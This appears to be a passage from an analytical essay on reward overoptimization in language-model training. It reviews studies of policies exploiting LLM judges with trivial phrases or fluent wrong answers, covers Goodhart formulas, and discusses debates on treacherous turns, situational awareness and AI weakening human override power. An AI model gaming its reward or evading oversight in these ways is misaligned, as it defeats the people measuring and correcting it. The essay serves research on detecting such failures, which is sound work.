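The policy had found a weakness that the judge already had before the training run. On a set of questions from several subjects, the same judge accepted the phrase 67% of the time. Among models that had played no part in the training, Llama 3 70B accepted it 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%.

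Larger judges were no more reliable. Averaged over ten empty or trivial replies to the same questions, the acceptance rate was 51% for the 72-billion-parameter judge and 9% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with that solution, ignoring the reply. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, the larger judge's average acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to zero.

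They also fine-tuned new judges on 20,000 examples of answers cut off after the first sentence, all labeled wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the trivial replies, including ones absent from the new training data. The test used a fixed list of replies, and a policy in training might find others that the judges accept.

### How a gradual process can look sudden

A policy can discover a flaw slowly and still collapse quickly. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 exploits the judge, and that each training step multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.2:

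| Training step | Share of answers that exploit the judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.04% |
| 40 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 36% |
| 80 | 96% |

The same rule applies at every step, but a developer who reads a few dozen answers would probably notice nothing until after step 40. Chance also affects the timing, because the policy can't learn from an answer it hasn't yet generated. At 500 answers per step, the first exploit would appear after 200 steps on average, and much later in some runs.

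In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this process in 325 training runs on programming tasks. A program with known loopholes checked the code. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half the answers exploited a loophole. Initially rare exploits could spread rapidly, but the starting rate alone didn't determine when onset occurred. Some policies that cheated more at the start reached onset later, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different steps.

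Although the change in behavior was sudden, its onset was still fairly predictable. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under new settings. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs under those settings. But the simulator is fitted to earlier runs in which a detector has already identified the cheating, so it cannot be used to anticipate a loophole that nobody has seen exploited.

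### Flaws that were there from the start

Scoring answers before training can show whether the reward was already flawed. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model's scores serve as the reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked the student's answers by the teacher's score before training began. The highest-scoring answers were almost never correct and were unusually long and repetitive. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common and the student collapsed. The student recovered when the researchers excluded these answers from training.

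Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, made 42 training runs on grade-school mathematics with 12 pairs of judge and policy. The judges saw no reference answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted. These are the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that began with 33% accuracy:

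| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Onset (step) | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 43% | 99% | 13 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 14 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 19 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 17 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% |

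Onset is the point at which the acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. Every judge accepted some wrong answers before training, and the policy learned to write more of the kind its judge accepted. These were fluent solutions with a mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Under the weakest judges, accuracy fell almost to zero within 150 steps. Under the strongest judge, accuracy didn't fall, although the judge came to accept nearly half of the wrong answers.

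*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also found that a policy exploited a weaker judge sooner, this time with much larger models. Neither experiment rules out a threshold like the ones in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations. Wang acknowledges this, having tested policies of only two sizes.

Making a judge more accurate can introduce a flaw that the policy learns to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a program to check mathematical answers and a small language model to recheck the ones it rejected. With an off-the-shelf small model, the policy's average benchmark score peaked at 57.3. Fine-tuning the small model raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned model, and its score peaked at 55.6, little better than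 the 55.0 it reached with the program alone. Huang and colleagues also found that models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with empty or garbled answers. Models that give only a verdict were more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation.

### When the judge changes too

The origin of the flaw is harder to establish in one set of experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the log-probability that the policy itself would reply "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to state that its answer was the only logical conclusion,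 or to repeat the answer over and over.

The judge was the policy with its current weights, so training could have created the weakness as well as exploited it. Two other results suggest that part of the weakness existed before training. Accuracy also peaked and then declined under two separate judges with fixed weights. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the policy's own judgment with those of three fixed models, the late collapse still happened, because most of the judges accepted the same empty reasoning. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that ensembles don't correct errors their members share.

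Giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse, and doing so for 10% kept accuracy stable. Stopping training early also prevented the collapse, but the judge remained as easy to exploit as before.

### Collapses with other causes

Training under an imperfect reward can collapse without overoptimization. If a policy is exploiting its judge, the judge's reward should stay high while true performance falls. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model's accuracy and its reward for correct formatting both fell to zero within 60 steps, and the size of the training updates spiked. A second run with the same random seeds didn't collapse. These results suggest that training was unstable, not that the model had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward.

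The two problems can occur in the same project. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a fast collapse that its developers traced to training samples with long identical openings. Separately, the policy learned to praise its own output, which raised the scores it got from a language-model judge. The developers countered this by basing part of the reward on fixed rules.

A fix for exploitation can also cause a collapse. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes small models that drifted toward giving little or no response when their only reward came from a judge's verdict. To prevent this, the researchers asked for full reasoning and gave no reward to programs shorter than four lines. In some runs, the models then received no reward and collapsed anyway.

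In other cases the cause is unknown. In one run in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which used a language model's verdicts on safety as the reward, the safety score fell to 0.429 shortly after step 100. In two runs with a simpler yes-or-no reward, the score never went below 0.71. *Jev-as-a-Reward* suggests that the verdicts, the random seed or both could have caused the drop.

Published cases can't show how common abrupt collapses are, because researchers are more likely to describe a run that fails spectacularly than one that slowly gets worse. Wang and colleagues' survey concludes that reward hacking in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse" and more often produces answers that only look good to the evaluator. Even a long decline can go unnoticed if nobody measures the true outcome. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which a hand-written reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy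 fell.

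## What gradual curves can and cannot show about sudden failure

People disagree about what the rising and falling curves imply for more capable systems. Some think the curves confirm the warnings based on Goodhart's law. Others see evidence that the failure is mild and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. Still others think the curves have no bearing on sudden failure.

### The curves as confirmation

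*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that people's power to override an AI hinders almost any goal it might have, so a capable agent with a fixed goal has a reason to weaken that power. The paper lists overoptimization, along with power-seeking and reward tampering, among tendencies that researchers can already measure and predict. Gao and colleagues offered better support for this reading when they noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's earlier model, in which a proxy omits things people value, had produced curves very similar to theirs.

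The rise and fall in the curves is a success for the theory, but several other models also produce it, including some in which the fall stops at the starting level. The curves are also not evidence that an agent would try to weaken human control, since a policy that pads its answers has not tried to do that. Clark accepts that it is an open question whether the most advanced systems represent being shut down as a bad outcome.

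### The curves as reassurance

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an online dialogue, an optimist called Simplicia defends the reassuring view against a pessimist called Doomimir. She points out that a neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause "a small performance reduction, rather than … death".

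The digit experiment works because random errors cancel out. If twenty random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets two, and the correct label gives the right digit a third. As Simplicia acknowledges, the right label has to be more common than any single wrong one. If most raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, the wrong label is more common, and a model trained on more data just learns it more reliably. The experiment also tests the network on ordinary images, whereas Doomimir worries about an optimizer that searches for whatever the network overrates.

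The 2022 formulas give the optimist a better argument. Let x be the distance at which optimization stops, divided by the distance at the peak. When we substitute this into the formulas, α and β cancel out, and the share of the peak gain that remains is

Best-of-n: x(2 − x)

Reinforcement learning: x(1 − log x)

| Distance, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
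|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

A developer can therefore miss the peak by a wide margin and still keep most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. By the formula, a run that continues for twice as many steps as it needed to reach the peak keeps about 61% of the peak gain.

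Practitioners' examples also tend to be mild. Lambert mentions wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than others, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Marklund and colleagues, who are among the more worried researchers, agree that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually correct the objective afterward.

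Stopping early usually requires gold scores or human ratings. Marklund and colleagues accept that stopping early can prevent a catastrophe, but point out that it also limits how much value a system can produce. A developer who wants more from the system will be more tempted to keep optimizing.

Some flaws may also appear after very little optimization. In an online discussion of the 2022 study, its lead author, posting as leogao, considered whether regularization, such as stopping early, could solve Goodhart's law in general. He thought it probably helps a lot but fails if the simplest lesson in the training data is a bad one. For example, a model might learn to report what a person would believe instead of what is true. A policy could learn to do this well before any peak, and ratings from the same people wouldn't reveal it.

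### The curves as the wrong test

Simplicia asks Doomimir whether his view makes any testable predictions. He replies, "Nonfatally testable? Not necessarily." Like Yudkowsky, he compares a deceptive system to a con man. According to Simplicia's summary in the sequel, *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir doesn't think the ease of getting today's models to do what people want has any bearing on whether alignment will fail.

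If the smooth decline in these curves can't test the prediction of a treacherous turn, it can't count as evidence for one either.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia replies that a mismatch between what people wanted and what a system learned should appear in its behavior under some conditions. Her example is a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went right. Randomizing the coin's position in a small percentage of the training games was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure, and says that people will have to predict such failures in very powerful systems. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to someone who predicts a sudden failure.

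The third view is therefore right about some kinds of failure, but how many depends on what the experiments were able to detect.

### How weak best-of-n is

Increasing the number of answers sampled per question from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 raises d, the quantity on the horizontal axis, only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Best-of-n can return only answers that the initial policy wrote. If the initial policy writes some kind of answer with probability p, the chance that such an answer appears among n draws is at most np, so best-of-n can't select one more often than that. At n = 60,000, a kind of answer that the initial policy writes once in six million attempts can make up at most 1% of the results. If a sudden failure depended on even rarer answers, the curve would hardly show it.

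Best-of-n sampling can make a behavior at most n times as common, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. Training a policy to always do something that the initial policy did once in a million attempts takes a KL divergence of as little as 13.8 nats. The policies behind Stiennon and colleagues' main results had moved 14 and 18 nats, so ordinary training can go far enough for this. Best-of-60,000, at 10 nats, could raise the same behavior to at most 6% of answers. On a plot against d, the square root of the KL divergence, 13.8 and 10 nats look close together, at 3.7 and 3.2.

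The objection is therefore strong against the best-of-n curves. It is weaker against the reinforcement learning experiments, in which policies moved 150 nats or more from the initial policy and average quality still mostly declined gradually. But a large KL divergence doesn't prove that a policy searched thoroughly for errors. In a 50-token summary, 250 nats is an average of 5 nats per token, so the chosen tokens are typically about 150 times as likely as they were under the initial policy. A change of style throughout the text would be enough to produce this. The overoptimized summaries look like an example, since nearly all of them follow one template.

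A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. If the initial policy manipulates the reader in one answer out of a thousand, the KL divergence of a policy that does so every time can be only 6.9 nats. A KL penalty discourages answers that the initial policy would almost never write, but flattery and threats are common in internet text, so a model trained on that text may write them often enough that the penalty does little to prevent them.

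### Averages and rare disasters

Each point on a curve is an average over many answers, which can hide a few terrible ones. If one answer in 10,000 scored 10 standard deviations below the rest, the average on the 2022 study's gold scale would fall by 0.001, far too little to notice on a plot. But at that rate, a service that answered 100 million questions a day would produce 10,000 such answers.

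Reading a sample of answers helps find failures only if they are fairly common. If 1,000 answers contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. In the comments on leogao's post, a reader asked whether the answers had changed qualitatively as optimization increased. The reply was that the researchers had included an example in the appendix but hadn't done much qualitative analysis.

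Gold scores may also understate how much worse one bad answer is than another, because comparisons show which answer raters prefer but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 5 points already means that raters choose the better answer 99.3% of the time. Widening the lead to 10 points lowers the training loss on that comparison by less than 0.007, so training does little to make a reward model widen it. The model may therefore give a rambling answer and a dangerous one similarly low scores, because raters would reject either in favor of a good answer. If a policy's answers suddenly went from useless to dangerous, the gold curve might hardly change.

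These calculations show what an average could hide, but they are not evidence that it hides anything. Researchers can look for rare failures by plotting the lowest 0.1% of gold scores alongside the average, or by reading the answers that received those scores. Wolf and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing full distributions, which revealed overoptimization that the averages had hidden. Correcting the compressed scale would be harder, because it would require a judge that rates how harmful an answer is.

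### Replies and actions

The policies in these experiments can only write replies, so a mild loss of quality is a poor guide to how much harm a capable agent could do. But that limit doesn't explain why the curves are smooth. A policy that can only write text can still switch quickly from good answers to worthless ones, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did when it began answering almost every question with the same empty phrase. The typical experiment could therefore have recorded a sudden loss of quality, and it is informative that it usually didn't.

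Agents may also differ from chatbots in what their objectives score. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score a system's actions, as when a model learns to imitate people, from objectives that score only outcomes. For a chatbot, the two are nearly the same, because the reward model reads the entire reply. But an agent rewarded for reducing power cuts can take many steps that affect the world without affecting its score. Marklund and colleagues regard outcome-based objectives as both the great promise and the great danger of superintelligent AI, since people can reward a system for curing a disease without knowing how to cure it.

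Developers usually stop training a model before releasing it, and Marklund and colleagues note that the released model isn't explicitly optimizing an outcome-based objective while people use it. They leave open when such a model would be safe, since it might still behave as if it were optimizing one.

People who doubt the case for catastrophe sometimes make a similar distinction between chatbots and agents. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one participant discusses training powerful AIs on outcomes for a very long time, until they become agents that pursue goals in many settings, and thinks this could be a very bad idea and more dangerous than ordinary language-model pretraining, though not obviously fatal. Another suggests that it would matter less if safer systems had already automated AI safety research at about a human level. Neither claims that evidence from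 chatbots settles what would happen with such agents.

### Policies that can't plan around the judge

Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. If they were right, the experiment couldn't have produced the sudden failures that depend on deception, so it can't show whether more capable systems would deceive.

The two characters in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* disagree about whether further training would create such a system. Doomimir argues that raters make mistakes, so a system that models how it earns approval will outscore one that has adopted the aims its raters intended. Simplicia replies that this would make sense if someone put an existing reasoner with its own goals into training, but that a language model is itself a model, not an agent that has a model of the world. Doomimir answers that this is true only for now,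 because any system that does powerful intellectual work will need a general ability to search for ways of reaching goals. Simplicia thinks the dispute depends on facts about how deep learning works, which nobody can settle by philosophy alone.

A reader of *The Standard Analogy* complained that the character Doomimir doesn't bring up situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in training. A policy can exploit a judge without this knowledge, since reinforcement learning repeats whatever scored well. But the knowledge would let it behave differently when nobody is measuring. No overoptimization curve could show that difference, because every point comes from scored answers.

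The 2022 study's most direct evidence on capability is its comparison of two policy sizes, which overoptimized to almost the same extent. The larger policy also moved less far in KL over the same number of training steps, so it wasn't approaching the proxy's errors faster. leogao called this "very preliminary evidence" at the scales tested, and suggested that further study could be relevant to whether models develop objectives of their own.

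Mahmoud and colleagues' 2026 experiment also found little difference between policy sizes. This strengthens the earlier result, because even their smallest policy was much more capable than the versions of GPT-3 used in 2022. The simple capability prediction, which concerns larger language models optimizing the same proxy, has therefore failed in two quite different experiments. It doesn't fail everywhere, since some of Pan and colleagues' control networks underwent phase transitions as they grew.

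Neither experiment tested capability in the early writers' broader sense, which includes understanding the judge and having many ways to act. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies were also much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so their result makes a sharp change with size less likely in the range they tested but provides little evidence about a threshold beyond it.

### Beyond the measured range

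Both 2022 formulas imply unlimited loss, but this is an extrapolation that nobody has observed. The earlier table of gains kept compares the two formulas when they have the same peak. They differ by only 10 to 14 percentage points at 0.5 and 1.5 times the peak distance, but at three times the peak distance, one predicts a loss of 30% of the peak gain and the other a loss ten times as large. The two forms fitted about equally well in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, so data near the peak may not be enough to choose between them.

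Expecting the gradual trend to continue is also extrapolation. Neither formula has a term for a sudden drop, so fitting either one to smooth data can never predict such a drop. The successful forecast for n = 60,000 is good evidence that average gold reward did not drop suddenly before d = 3.2, but the forecast would have succeeded equally well if there had been a sudden drop at d = 5.

### Whether the predictions could have failed

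The prediction that gold reward would decline was much more likely to fail than the prediction of a gap between proxy and gold reward. Gold reward could have kept rising throughout the experiments, as it does in theory when the only error is independent normal noise. If it had done so with many different proxies, even in long reinforcement learning runs, that would have been strong evidence against the prediction of decline.

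The capability prediction was also testable, and its simplest form failed. Gao and colleagues wrote that one might have expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster, and they called the actual result contrary to intuition. The result should have made researchers less confident that a larger policy would reach its peak much earlier. Redefining capability afterward as understanding of the judge may be reasonable, since the early writers did emphasize understanding, but these experiments then don't count as support for the prediction.

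Abruptness is the hardest prediction to judge, because the early writers didn't say how much optimization would come before the fall or how steep it would be. *Embedded Agency* came closest to a claim that the 2022 study could test when it described extremal Goodhart as a sharp change with little warning. The study's average curves are evidence against that claim for the reward models and distances it covered, but not against a treacherous turn, which would require a policy able to plan one.

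Clark concedes, in reply to a critic of the wider argument about power-seeking AI, that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Much of the early writing on Goodhart's law also gives a direction without a magnitude. Clark also lists four results that would count against *The Veto Variable*, but current methods can test for only one of them.

The collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported shows that overoptimization isn't always gradual. A more defensible version of the reassuring view is that average quality declines gradually when developers optimize moderately against a reward model learned from comparisons. Results so far generally support this version, but it doesn't cover an agent with an outcome-based reward.

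Deng and colleagues forecast when cheating would take over, which shows that predictions about sudden failure can be specific, at least when the loophole is already known. Researchers who expect a sudden failure could make a similar forecast for a particular judge and a series of increasingly capable policies, stating in advance where the worst answers would drop below the trend. Those who don't expect one could predict that the smooth curve will still hold at a distance nobody has measured yet.
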